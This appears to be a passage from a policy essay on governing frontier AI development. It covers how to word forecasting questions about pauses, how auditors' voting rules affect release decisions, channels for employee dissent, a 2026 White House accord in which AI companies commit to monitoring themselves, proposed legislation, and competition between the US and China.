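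Such questions need careful wording because the condition can itself be evidence about the risk. Suppose companies pause if, and only if, test results are alarming. After alarming results, the risk is 30% without a pause and 20% with one. Otherwise, the risk is 4%. A forecaster would correctly put the risk at 20% if a company pauses and 4% if it doesn't, which makes pausing look dangerous even though each pause cuts the risk by a third. The question should therefore specify that the pause happens for a reason unrelated to the test results, such as a court ruling.

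Researchers outside the companies may also know too little about a company's practices to answer. A regular, anonymous survey of all technical staff, with the same questions at each company, would help. It would also show how many employees share the doubts Mills described.

### Giving expert opinion some force

Amodei's first proposal is for outside evaluators to work inside AI companies, with access similar to an employee's, to check whether the companies follow their stated practices. Anthropic has begun doing this. But an evaluator who can only report a problem can't prevent anyone from ignoring it, and the METR review showed how much the evidence available to outsiders can leave out.

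If auditors had the power to stop a release, the rule for combining their judgements would matter a great deal. Suppose three auditors each have an independent 20% chance of misjudging a system, whether it is safe or dangerous:

| Rule for release | Chance of releasing a dangerous system | Chance of blocking a safe one |
|---|---|---|
| All three must approve | 0.8% | 49% |
| Two of three must approve | 10% | 10% |
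| One approval is enough | 49% | 0.8% |

The strictest rule suits systems that could cause an irreversible catastrophe, but it would often delay useful ones. A company that can choose its own auditor may end up close to the last row if it can find out beforehand which auditor is most likely to approve.

Formal channels for dissent could bring warnings to the people in charge sooner. In March 2024, TIME's *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought* described a report for the US State Department, based on conversations with more than 200 experts. Many worried employees thought they would lose influence over later decisions if they spoke out publicly. A company could let staff take an objection to its board or an outside evaluator, and require managers to answer it in writing before a release.

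A channel for raising objections is not enough by itself. On the evening before the Challenger launch, engineers at the company that made the boosters advised against launching in the cold, and their managers overruled them. But if every employee had a veto, one mistaken pessimist could block anything. A reasonable middle course is to require managers to answer objections in writing, so that they could still go ahead but couldn't later deny that they had been warned.

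In September 2026, six technology leaders signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page agreement with President Trump. The signatories were Amodei, Musk, Pichai, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Under the accord, each company monitors its own models, has an internal team check those controls, hires an external auditor or evaluator, and appoints an independent board committee to oversee the work. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that Trump called the accord "morally binding" but that it is not legally enforceable, and that Microsoft's chief executive attended the meeting without signing.

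Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that the agreement doesn't provide for a common government-appointed auditor or a single way of testing models. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Boards and employees can still hold their companies to these public commitments. But a voluntary promise does least to restrain the developer most inclined to go ahead, and under the unilateralist's curse that developer matters most.

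Legislation could bind that developer too. Amodei's November proposals include compulsory risk assessments, outside audits and a speed limit on AI that improves itself. Mowshowitz (2026) complains in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei asserts, rather than argues, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. The proposals don't depend on that belief, since someone far more pessimistic could support the same audits. Laws also take time, which is a more practical objection. Amodei accepts this and wants companies to agree on standards in the meantime, but he says some coordination between them is legally difficult without government support, as The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports.

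Governments also compete. Alberto recounts in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Trump rejected Amodei's call for a slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins", while China's Global Times described the call as an attempt to hold back Chinese AI. The White House has since taken steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. The hotline could help each government learn of a dangerous failure in the other's country, but it doesn't commit either to slowing down.
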